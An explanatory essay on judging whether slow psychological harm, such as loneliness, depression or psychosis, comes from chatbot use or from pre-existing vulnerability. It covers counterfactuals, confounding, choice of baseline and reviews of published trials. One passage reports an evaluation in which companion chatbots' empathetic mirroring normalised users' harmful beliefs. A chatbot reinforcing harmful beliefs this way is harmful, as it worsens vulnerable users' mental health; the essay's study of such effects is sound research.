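# Attributing Slow-Developing Psychological Harm to Chatbot Use or to Pre-existing Vulnerability

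## What it means to say that a chatbot caused a slow harm

Chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, and many people now use them for company or emotional support. The heaviest users tend to be lonelier than other people, but, as MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* notes, it is unclear whether chatbots cause the loneliness or lonely people seek them out. Cumulative psychological harm is a lasting worsening of someone's mental health or social life that builds up over many conversations and may not be visible in any single exchange. Besides chatbot use, the other possible cause of this harm is pre-existing vulnerability, meaning a condition or circumstance from before the chatbot use, such as loneliness, depression or a tendency to psychosis, that raises the risk of the same harm.

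Denise, an invented example, is 34, has moved to a new city for a job and spends most evenings alone. She was lonely before she tried a chatbot. In January she starts talking to one every day, at first for twenty minutes after dinner, and by autumn for two or three hours a night. Her father falls ill in June. The company replaces the chatbot's underlying model twice during the year. In December her doctor diagnoses depression, and her sister is sure the chatbot caused it.

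The sister may be right. But at least five explanations fit what she has seen:

- The chatbot caused the decline. Perhaps the evenings with it took the place of evenings in which Denise would have made friends.
- Her loneliness caused both things. It sent her to the chatbot and, separately, it wore her down.
- The decline drove the use. Depression was already setting in by spring, people had become tiring, and the chatbot was the easiest company left.
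- The chatbot and the loneliness worked together. Someone with a full social life could have used it just as much and come to no harm, and Denise without it would have stayed lonely but not become depressed.
- The two coincided by chance. Her father's illness brought on the depression, and the chatbot was simply there that year.

Some of these can be true at once, in different proportions. Ordinary wording can also assume one of them without saying so. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the phrase "AI-induced psychosis" because "induced" attributes the psychosis mainly to the technology, when the people concerned may already have had vulnerabilities that led them to use chatbots intensely.

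### The causal effect for one person

To choose among the explanations one has to say what "caused" means. Epidemiologists mostly use a counterfactual definition: a causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under a stated alternative. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, gives it for a single individual at a single time, as the outcome under one condition minus the outcome under another. For Denise the exposure, that is, the chatbot use whose effect is in question, is a year of daily conversation with this particular chatbot for company. Let the outcome Y be her December score on a depression questionnaire where higher is worse. The effect on her is then

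Y(use) − Y(alternative).

Suppose she scores 16. If she would have scored 9 after a year without the chatbot, it caused seven points of harm. If she would have scored 16 anyway, the effect is zero, however many hours she spent on it. If she would have scored 19, the effect is minus three, meaning the chatbot protected her even though she got worse the whole time she was using it. Her sister saw only that she got worse, so she has no way of noticing that last possibility.

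A full description of Denise's year without the chatbot has to include what she would have done with those evenings instead. This is the counterfactual baseline, and a different baseline can give a different effect. Höfler requires the baseline to be something that could, in principle, have happened to that person at that time.

Under this definition, the chatbot is a cause if it did the harm alone or only in combination with her loneliness, because a cause has to make the difference but doesn't have to be enough by itself. It is not a cause if the loneliness, the early depression or her father's illness would have brought her to the same score without the chatbot.

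Nobody can observe both terms of the subtraction. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart and dies five days later. If we knew by "divine revelation" that he would have lived without the transplant, we could say that the transplant killed him, but we never know this. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, calls this difficulty by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

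More information about Denise does not solve the problem by itself, because even a complete log of her messages would only record the year with the chatbot. Comparing her score in December with her score in January doesn't help much either, because the January score is not what she would have scored in December without the chatbot. Eleven more months of loneliness might have harmed her considerably anyway. A person can test a headache pill by taking it on some days and not others, but Denise can't live the same year twice, and if the harm lasts, she would start a second year without the chatbot in a worse state than she started the first.

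So researchers look at groups. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that epidemiologists use other people as substitutes for the missing outcome because a causal effect can never be seen. It also says that, for a yes-or-no outcome such as depression, every person belongs to one of four types. Some would become depressed with or without the chatbot, some in neither case, some only with it and some only without it. Denise used the chatbot and became depressed, so either she would have become depressed anyway or she did so only because of the chatbot.

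Studying a group can reveal the average of the individual effects. Suppose that, of 100 people much like Denise, 30 would be depressed after a year of daily use and 20 after a year without it. The average effect is ten extra cases per hundred. That could mean that the chatbot harmed ten people and helped nobody, or that it harmed twenty and prevented depression in ten others. The average is the same in both cases, and we can't tell from it which of the 30 are depressed because of the chatbot.

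### Where the comparison goes wrong

Estimating even the average effect requires an estimate of what would have happened to users without the chatbot. Non-users can provide this only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the outcome, and there are good reasons to think they are not.

Confounding is a difference between users and non-users that affects the outcome and so distorts the apparent effect of use. Denise was lonely in January, and loneliness can lead to depression without any chatbot use. If we compare her with a non-user who has a wide circle of friends, part of the gap in their December scores is due to the non-user's friendships.

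The main source of confounding here is self-selection, because people decide whether to use a chatbot and how much. Denise chose to use one for two hours a night, and whatever led her to do so (an empty flat, shyness, poor sleep) may also have made her more likely to become depressed. Random assignment deals with this by assigning use by chance, which, as Bulbulia explains, balances the groups on average, even on characteristics that no one measured.

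Reverse causation means that the supposed outcome causes the exposure. If Denise was becoming depressed by March and began to avoid her colleagues, the depression could explain her long evenings with the chatbot. A survey in December would still find a heavy user with depression. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use.

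Feedback occurs when chatbot use changes a person's state and that change affects later use. Denise talks to the chatbot instead of accepting an invitation, feels more cut off, and talks to it longer the next night. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes a similar loop as plausible in severe illness: psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then compounds the illness. Feedback complicates statistical analysis because, as Höfler explains, the same measurement can be both an effect and a cause. Denise's mood in June is partly a result of her use in spring and partly a cause of her use in autumn. Simply adjusting for it may remove some of the effect under study, but ignoring it leaves the confounding in.

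### Why slow harm is harder to trace

All of this applies to sudden harms too, but they often come with evidence of what caused them. In Höfler's example of a shooting, ballistics can match the bullet to a gun, and an autopsy can rule out the remote possibility that the victim's heart happened to fail at the same moment. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user takes it that evening, the evidence is roughly similar, with a message, a time and an injury that fits. Denise's depression has no such message, time or injury to link it to the chatbot.

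Eleven months passed between her first conversation and the diagnosis. Her father's illness is the obvious alternative cause, but there will have been others that she would not think to mention. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that people's goals and circumstances also change over months of use, so someone who first opened a chatbot for recipes may later want something quite different from it. A longer delay therefore leaves more such changes to rule out.

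The amount of use changes as well. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who used Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. Of the 439 participants who answered a second survey about twelve months after the first, 108 had stopped using chatbots. It is unclear whether someone who used one heavily until August and then quit should count as a user or a non-user. For Denise, "daily use" covers both twenty minutes a day in January and three hours a day in October. If the harm comes from the total, or only from the heaviest months, or only above some threshold, a yes-or-no question about daily use will obscure the link between use and harm.

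The chatbot changes too, unlike an air pollutant, and outsiders often cannot tell when or how. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal updates and moderation policies, so they could not say whether such a change had affected their participants. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) count this among the main obstacles in their outline of a study of a year of chatbot use and new depression in teenagers. They add that a chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who spend the same number of hours with the same model still have different exposures.

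It would help to know whether harms cluster around particular model versions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, finds that onset was concentrated in the second and third quarters of 2025. This cluster might reflect a change in the models, but it might just as easily reflect growth in the number of users or a wave of news stories that prompted people to come forward. Because the reports are retrospective and were not collected for research, the paper draws no causal conclusion. It recommends studies that follow people forward in time and link their outcomes to model releases and updates.

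If Denise's sister read the whole year of transcripts looking for the message that caused the harm, she might find only kind ones. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that harm came most often from supportive replies that mirrored the user's feelings and so made harmful beliefs or behaviour seem normal, and seldom from hostile replies. The evaluation used five invented users on one platform, so it is weak evidence of how common this pattern is, but it does show that a search for cruel or dangerous sentences can miss this pattern.

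The timing of a user's messages can provide information that no single message does. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who shows some sign of poor mental health ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but the same signs spread over ten weekly conversations, in about the same number of words, may point to someone in growing trouble. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) similarly reports, from simulated conversations with six models, that short tests can overestimate long-term safety because some risks emerge only after repeated interaction. The users were simulated too, so the result concerns what chatbots come to say over time, not whether hearing it harms real people.

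### Four outcomes that need separate answers

So far, "harm" has meant Denise's depression. Public discussion tends to use the word for at least four different things without distinguishing them, and the five explanations may not hold equally well for each.

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company, which is different from being alone, so *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, treats loneliness and the amount of socialising with other people as separate outcomes. Denise was lonely at the start, so her loneliness in December isn't by itself evidence that the chatbot harmed her. Only a change beyond what would have happened without the chatbot could be evidence of harm.

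Low mood ranges from a bad few weeks to a depressive illness, so studies have to set a threshold. In their hypothetical study, Parikh and colleagues would count either a new clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a depression questionnaire for adolescents. They would admit only teenagers with no earlier diagnosis, but these could still include some whose depression had already begun unnoticed.

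In one sense, the chatbot trivially caused Denise's dependence on it, since she could not depend on a chatbot she had never used. The open questions are whether the dependence is itself a harm, whether it leads to other harms, and whether she would have come to depend on something else without the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* also separates emotional dependence from problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences for the user), and a person can be attached to a chatbot without using it compulsively.

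Psychosis (losing touch with reality, for instance through fixed false beliefs) and suicidal crisis are separate kinds of harm. They are rarer and far more dangerous, and they can become acute within days even after months of build-up. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests that dependence on a chatbot may interact with a vulnerability to psychosis, but it is a viewpoint article, and the suggestion only makes sense if dependence and psychosis are treated as distinct.

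Studies do not always measure different psychological outcomes separately. Zhang and colleagues combine life satisfaction, good and bad mood, loneliness, belonging and social support into a single well-being score. This is a reasonable way to get a steadier measure, but the parts did not change together. Between the two surveys, the average rating for belonging fell from 4.50 to 3.82, while the rating for feeling bad most of the time barely changed, from 4.57 to 4.54. The combined score therefore cannot show whether chatbots make people depressed. Such a survey also cannot show whether they cause psychosis. A few hundred participants may be enough to detect a small change in average loneliness, but quite possibly none of them will become psychotic during the study, whether or not chatbots raise the risk.

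## Compared with what: no chatbot, another person, social media or a different chatbot

The size of the harm depends on how Denise would have spent her evenings if she had never tried the chatbot. Suppose that four groups of similar people each spend half an hour a day on a different activity for a month, then fill in a loneliness questionnaire on which a higher score means lonelier. The averages are invented.

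| Daily activity | Loneliness after a month |
|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 48 |
| Writing a journal | 49 |
| Talking to another person | 44 |
| Scrolling through social media | 51 |

The chatbot users end up three points less lonely than the people who scrolled social media and four points lonelier than the people who talked to somebody. They differ from the people who wrote in a journal by one point, which is small enough to treat as no difference. Depending on the comparison group, the same table can correctly be read as showing that chatbots ease loneliness, worsen it or have no effect on it. The claim that chatbots are harmful therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the alternative.

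### Six baselines and who needs them

| Baseline | Question it answers | Who most needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on as usual | What happens to people when they add a chatbot to the life they already lead? | People deciding whether to start; public health officials |
| A neutral activity, such as journaling or word games | Does the conversation do anything beyond filling a few minutes a day? | Researchers looking for the mechanism |
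| Contact with a person | Can a chatbot stand in for human company? | Universities, charities and families deciding which to provide |
| Social media or video | Is a chatbot better or worse than the other things on the same phone? | Parents; people who would otherwise be scrolling |
| Professional care | Does a chatbot help as much as a therapist would? | Health services; patients who could get either |
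| The same chatbot designed differently | Which features help and which hurt? | Developers; regulators who can require a change |

Carrying on as usual is the comparison closest to what people normally mean when they ask whether chatbots do harm, because it includes everything users would otherwise have done, in the usual proportions. A French trial that Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* used this baseline. After 28 days, the chatbot group was lonelier than the group that had carried on as usual.

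Surveys also have baselines, though they are easier to overlook. When Zhang and colleagues analysed their two surveys of Character.AI users, they coded everyone who had quit as having zero use. They therefore compared more chatbot use with less, regardless of what the quitters were doing instead.

### Relief straight after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes a real experiment much like the invented table. People recruited online spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, typing to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to the same chatbot but believed it was human. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after.

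| Fifteen minutes of | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot that they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the person did. Its advantage over doing nothing was almost twelve points, but nearly five of those came from the do-nothing group getting lonelier. People in that group sat alone with their thoughts, with no device, human or pet. Hardly anyone chooses to spend an evening like that, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of any alternative.

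The result for video is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The fall after using the chatbot was statistically significant and the fall after watching YouTube narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), but that doesn't establish that the two activities differ. The groups were also small and started at quite different levels. De Freitas and colleagues excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, although the results pointed the same way with them included. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 in April 2023, and models have improved greatly since.

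"Another person" also needs qualifying. The human partner was a stranger, a fellow participant on the same paid-task website who typed for 15 minutes because it was part of the job. Matching that stranger is a real achievement for a chatbot, but we can learn little from it about how a chatbot compares with a friend.

A second experiment by De Freitas and colleagues lasted a week and used a GPT-4 chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The 314 people in the chatbot group talked to it for 15 minutes a day, while a comparison group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt. The chatbot group's average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, and on most days its scores after talking were lower than the comparison group's.

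However, both groups became less lonely over the week, at similar rates. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as a form of care. Without the comparison group, readers could easily have credited the chatbot with this decline. The daily drop also stayed about the same size after the first day. If loneliness falls by six points every evening but by only about one point from one day to the next, most of the relief must be gone by the next session. This pattern is compatible with a chatbot that helps people over a year, harms them or makes no difference.

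### Company, journaling and word games over several weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) measured loneliness over a longer period and reached a different conclusion about human contact. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know. Some texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on day 15.

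404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students with a human partner and by about 2% in both the chatbot and diary groups. Only the fall in the human group was statistically significant. In this one trial, then, the chatbot reduced loneliness less than a person did and no more than a diary.

Both kinds of pair exchanged eight to ten messages a day, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so neither low use nor coldness explains why two weeks of chatting with it did not reduce loneliness. Chatting did bring some relief in the moment, as in De Freitas's experiments, since students reported less negative mood after it than after journaling. Li suspects that students lacked the chance to give support as well as receive it, because they showed much less empathy towards the chatbot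 than towards each other.

The human partners may also have helped more for other reasons. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which isn't possible with a chatbot. A fellow student can also invite you to a study group, and a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, the study compared a partner who got to know the student with one that started afresh every day, and a chatbot with memory might have done better.

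A university deciding what to offer new students may not need to know which explanation is right. The face-to-face meeting and the study-group invitations are part of the human option, so the university's comparison should include them. A psychologist who wants to know whether artificial empathy works differently from human empathy has to remove them, so the same human baseline is too crude for that question.

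Most of these students were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing *New York Times* games such as Wordle and Connections as a neutral activity. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and both groups took part about 6.6 days a week. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured by a broad questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging) or how they thought the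 activity had affected their relationships.

The one exception was that on days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the players. The difference was gone by day 21. It could have been a good or a bad sign, because the questionnaire asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A chatbot that makes people keener to see their friends would raise the score, but so would one that leaves them feeling deprived.

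The trial found no significant difference in loneliness, but it could easily have missed a modest harm or benefit. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The trial also compared Replika only with word games. If three weeks of Wordle made people slightly less lonely, or slightly more, a chatbot with the same effect would appear to have none.

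Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had done more for their relationships. But here they were comparing Replika users with one another, using participants' own ratings of how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been. Each participant had to guess what the three weeks would have been like without it. One may have imagined quiet evenings with a book, and another rows with a flatmate. Self-ratings of this kind therefore have a different baseline for each person, which the researcher can't see.

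Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had continued playing, while 22% of the Replika users had continued chatting. This is some evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming, but the Replika users had been paid to try it, and people who seek out a chatbot on their own may respond differently.

### Social media as the alternative

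If chatbots take time away from social media, as many people would guess, it matters whether social media is itself bad for users. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on that question, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

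Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. These gains are small; the Facebook one would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to a little above the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the many outcomes they tested. They ran the experiment jointly with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, although the independent academics had final say over the analysis and text.

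The experiment had no chatbot group, so it can't show that replacing social media with a chatbot would be slightly good for people, even if social media is slightly bad for them. It also measured general mood, not loneliness, and did so in the weeks before an unusually tense election. The participants were people willing to give up their accounts for money, and less than one percent of the users Meta invited completed the study.

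We also can't compare Replika with Facebook by combining two separate experiments. Suppose one found that Replika is about as good as word games, and the other found that Facebook is slightly worse than whatever people do when they leave it. To conclude that Replika is better than Facebook, we would also have to show that word games and those other activities are equally good for the same people on the same measure, which no one has done.

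Allcott and colleagues had phone-tracking data for roughly a quarter of participants. In this group, about three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time freed by leaving Instagram. Only the Facebook group gained any noticeable time offline, about nine minutes a day. The experiment therefore largely compared Facebook or Instagram with other apps on the same phone.

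These results come from Facebook users in 2020. A chatbot user who stopped in 2026 might go back to Instagram, call her sister, sleep longer or open a different chatbot, and we can't infer the proportions from an experiment on leaving Facebook. The same method would work for chatbots, however. Researchers could pay regular users to stop for six weeks and track how they spend the time instead, which would measure both the effect of stopping and the alternative that produced it.

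Allcott and colleagues also tried to reproduce their experimental results from the same data using ordinary statistical methods, first comparing heavier with lighter users and then following individuals over time. Both methods gave estimates that erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Chatbot surveys that rely on these methods could be misleading in the same way.

### Therapists and other chatbots

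None of these experiments included a therapist, so we can't tell from them whether a chatbot is a good substitute for one. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 419 trials in which psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. That effect is smaller than the margin of error in the Replika trial, so Guingrich and Graziano might well have found no significant difference even if the chatbot had helped or harmed people by that much.

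A comparison with professional care also raises the possibility that the chatbot delayed treatment. Denise saw her doctor in December. If, without the chatbot, she would have gone in May because she had nowhere else to take her troubles, then the chatbot's effect on her includes seven months without treatment, even if every conversation was pleasant and left her feeling a little better. Comparing the chatbot with a diary or a word game would not reveal this delay, unless the diary or game happened to send people to the doctor sooner. But for a patient who has to wait a year for an appointment, the practical alternative to a chatbot during that year is waiting, not therapy.

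Comparing a chatbot with another version of itself answers a narrower question, but can answer it quite precisely. De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on the same GPT-4 model. One was a warm companion, another was a general assistant told to stay formal and unemotional, and the third would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant. It rose by half a point with the limited tool, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

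Since the underlying model was the same, the differences must come from the instructions and the presentation. "Feeling heard" accounted for more of the gap than perceived competence did. On a 100-point scale, the companion scored 71 for making people feel heard and the assistant scored 25. But the assistant also had no human name, and its typing notice read "Processing your request, please wait", so the experiment can't separate the effect of warm replies from the effect of the other cues.

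A developer can act on a result like this immediately, because changing a chatbot's instructions is easy. But a comparison between versions can't detect a harm they share. If every version kept people at home equally often, the comparison would show no harm. The four-week ChatGPT trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* has this limitation because, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, it had no group without a chatbot.

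### A person with nobody to talk to

A housebound man of 82 has outlived his wife and close friends. He starts talking to a chatbot for an hour every evening, and a month later he scores 48 on the invented scale. People who talked to another person scored 44. Has the chatbot made him four points lonelier?

There is a good case for saying no. A baseline has to be something that could have happened, and nobody was going to visit him. He would probably have watched television or scrolled instead, which would have left him at about 51. Compared with that, the chatbot helped. Telling him to talk to a person instead would be correct, but it would not give him anyone to talk to. If good human company were the baseline, books, crosswords and the radio would also count as harmful, since most of them would do less good than an hour with a friend.

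The opposite argument is that "available" should include human contact that could be arranged. In Li's trial, the researchers paired students with strangers and asked for one meaningful message a day, which is about as cheap as a social programme can be. If the man's local council is deciding whether to pay for companion chatbots or for volunteers to telephone people like him, human contact is one of the two options, and leaving it out of the comparison would settle the decision in advance. Comparing products only with what people already have will also make almost any product look good for the worst-off, since even YouTube does well compared with sitting alone with one's thoughts.

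Chatbot use may also change the alternatives a person has. If Denise keeps turning down her colleagues' invitations so that she can stay in with her chatbot, and they stop asking, she will have nobody to see on a Friday by autumn. Someone who began the comparison in October would conclude that her realistic alternative was being alone in her flat, and that the chatbot was a comfort. The baseline for a slow harm therefore has to start before the chatbot use does, or it will include damage the chatbot has already done.

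Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Only a comparison with the realistic alternative can show whether the chatbot caused this man harm. The desirable alternative is the right comparison for judging whether other people owed him more than leaving him with a chatbot. A company confuses the two questions when it defends selling chatbots to care homes on the ground that the residents had no visitors anyway, and so does a critic who cites the four points as damage that the chatbot did.

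A company's promises also affect which comparison is fair. De Freitas and colleagues quote an advertisement in which Replika is "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". A product sold as a friend can fairly be compared with friends, but if the same software were sold as a way to pass a dull evening, it would only need to be better than watching television.

Researchers can find out someone's realistic alternative by asking them. At the start of the four-week trial behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. This is a sensible question to ask beforehand, although what people say they would do may differ from what they would actually do.

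The answers matter because users give up different things, and the average effect depends on the mix. The invented scores illustrate this if we assume they apply to everybody. If 20 of every 100 chatbot users would otherwise have spent the time with people and 80 would have scrolled, their average score without the chatbot would have been 49.6, so the chatbot's 48 is an improvement. If 60 would have been with people and 40 scrolling, the average would have been 46.8, so the same chatbot has made its users lonelier. A chatbot could therefore be good for the housebound and bad for students, and its overall effect could reverse as it spreads from one group to the other.

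### Direct harm and missed benefit

These cases contain two complaints about chatbots, direct harm and missed benefit. Direct harm means that someone ends up worse off than if they had carried on as usual without the chatbot. A missed benefit means that they are no worse off than that, but worse off than they would have been with something better. Telling the two apart requires the score of people who carried on as usual, which the invented table doesn't include.

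If people would have scored 48 in ordinary life, the same as with the chatbot, then the chatbot did no direct harm, and the four-point gap with human contact is entirely a missed benefit. If they would have scored 45, three of the four points are direct harm, because the chatbot raised the score from 45 to 48, and only the remaining point is a missed benefit. The gap between 48 and 44 is the same in both cases, so a trial that compares a chatbot only with human contact can't distinguish them.

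In Li's trial, students with a chatbot did worse than students with a human partner but no worse than students who wrote a sentence a day, a task small enough to resemble carrying on as usual. This is evidence that the chatbot group missed a benefit of having a human partner. According to UBC's account, the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier. The French trial included a group that did carry on as usual, so the extra loneliness it found may be direct harm, at least among people who chat with a bot because a researcher has asked them to.

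Someone who stays lonely for ten years because a chatbot was just pleasant enough to keep her from looking for company has been directly harmed. Some would say that the distinction hardly matters to her, since she has lost a great deal whatever we call it. But if she would have looked for company without the chatbot, the company she would have found is part of her realistic alternative, and losing it leaves her worse off than if she had carried on as usual. Social displacement, in which chatbot use takes the place of time with other people, causes harm in this way, and a trial of a few weeks may be too short to detect it.

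The distinction between direct harm and a missed benefit matters more for blame and remedies. Direct harm is a reason to change the product, warn people about it or compensate them. A missed benefit is mainly a reason to provide the better alternative. Withdrawing the chatbot without providing that alternative could leave the housebound man watching television and feeling three points lonelier.

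## Why unwell and lonely people are over-represented among heavy users

Students who use companion chatbots seem to be lonelier than other students. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a sample of users in which 90% were lonely, against 53% of comparable students. Chatbots may have made some of them lonely, but a gap like this would also appear if chatbots had no effect and lonely students were more drawn to them.

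A hypothetical example shows how large such a gap can get. In a population of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Over a year, 30% of the lonely people and 5% of the others become depressed, whether or not they use a chatbot heavily.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 people, 30 depressed | 100 people, 30 depressed |
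| Not lonely | 80 people, 4 depressed | 720 people, 36 depressed |
| Total | 180 people, 34 depressed (18.9%) | 820 people, 66 depressed (8.0%) |

Heavy users are about 2.35 times as likely to be depressed as everyone else. This difference arises entirely because 56% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 12% of everyone else, so taking away every chatbot would not prevent any cases of depression. Surveying a million people in the same proportions would give the same ratio and only make researchers more confident of it.

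### What a survey of Character.AI users found

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Participants answered only once, unlike those in the two surveys described earlier. They reported their well-being, how intensely they used chatbots, how much they confided in them and how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Of the participants, 237 also donated chat logs, totaling 4,664 sessions.

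Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on the measure. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for use, but 51.0% described their favourite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. On all three measures, more companionship use was associated with lower well-being.

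The main result in the current version of the paper is a regression coefficient of −0.48, though people often quote it as −0.47 and it is easy to mistake for a correlation. People who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot scored 0.48 lower on well-being than people who named another reason, after adjusting for intensity and length of use, gender, age and being single. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.70 to −0.25.

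Zhang and colleagues' coefficient of −0.47 for companionship use probably means a gap in well-being of about half a point on the questionnaire's original scale. They label their coefficients as standardised, which might suggest a gap of about half a standard deviation, but the model's intercept (its starting value before other terms are added) is 4.57, which makes sense only on the original scale. A correlation of −0.47 would be a much stronger claim, because companionship use alone would then account for 22% of the variation in well-being (0.47 squared), whereas all the variables in the model together account for less than 14%.

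The −0.47 in the same table is the figure for being single. It doesn't prove that being single lowers well-being by half a point, because unhappy people may also find it harder to meet a partner, and the same caution applies to the companionship figure.

More intense use, however, was associated with higher well-being (coefficient 0.27). Anyone who reads the −0.48 as harm from companionship should, by the same reasoning, read the 0.27 as a benefit of heavy use, though it could just as well reflect who uses chatbots intensely. The intensity scale also includes questions about emotional connection to chatbots, so it measures enthusiasm as well as hours. The positive link did not appear in the analysis of donated chats.

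Among people who mainly wanted companionship, the link with low well-being was stronger when use was more intense. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. People who rely on a chatbot may get used to going to it when they could have gone to a friend. Or the unhappiness may come first and lead people to seek company from a chatbot and use it heavily. They write that "we cannot establish causality" from a single survey, because of possible confounding and reverse causation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds no clear evidence in the wider literature that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

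Comparing people by purpose may make self-selection worse. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. Someone who says she mainly wants company is describing her life as well as her chatbot use. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer close relatives and friends were more likely to give companionship as their main reason.

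### Three ways to make the groups comparable

The obvious remedy is to compare people who are alike. In the invented population, this means comparing lonely heavy users with other lonely people, and heavy users who aren't lonely with other people who aren't. The rate is then 30% in both lonely groups and 5% in both of the other groups, so the apparent harm disappears. Regression does much the same thing with many characteristics at once.

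This worked because the survey identified exactly who was lonely. Suppose instead that its loneliness question identified only half of the lonely people, both among heavy users and among everyone else. The 100 it missed would be grouped with the 800 people who were not lonely. In that combined group, 14.6% of heavy users and 6.6% of everyone else would be depressed, a ratio of 2.2. Most of the false effect would remain even though the researchers had adjusted for loneliness.

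Studies sometimes don't measure relevant characteristics. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and other characteristics, but had no record of whether users were lonely or depressed before they first opened the app.

Researchers can account for hundreds of characteristics together by matching people on a propensity score, which is their estimated probability of becoming a user. A statistical model estimates this probability from everything measured before anyone started using chatbots, and researchers then compare users with non-users who had about the same score. In the invented population, every lonely person has a score of 0.5 and everyone else 0.1, so matching gives the right answer. Like ordinary adjustment, though, matching can't account for characteristics that nobody recorded. It also doesn't work for people so likely to become users that no comparable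 non-user exists.

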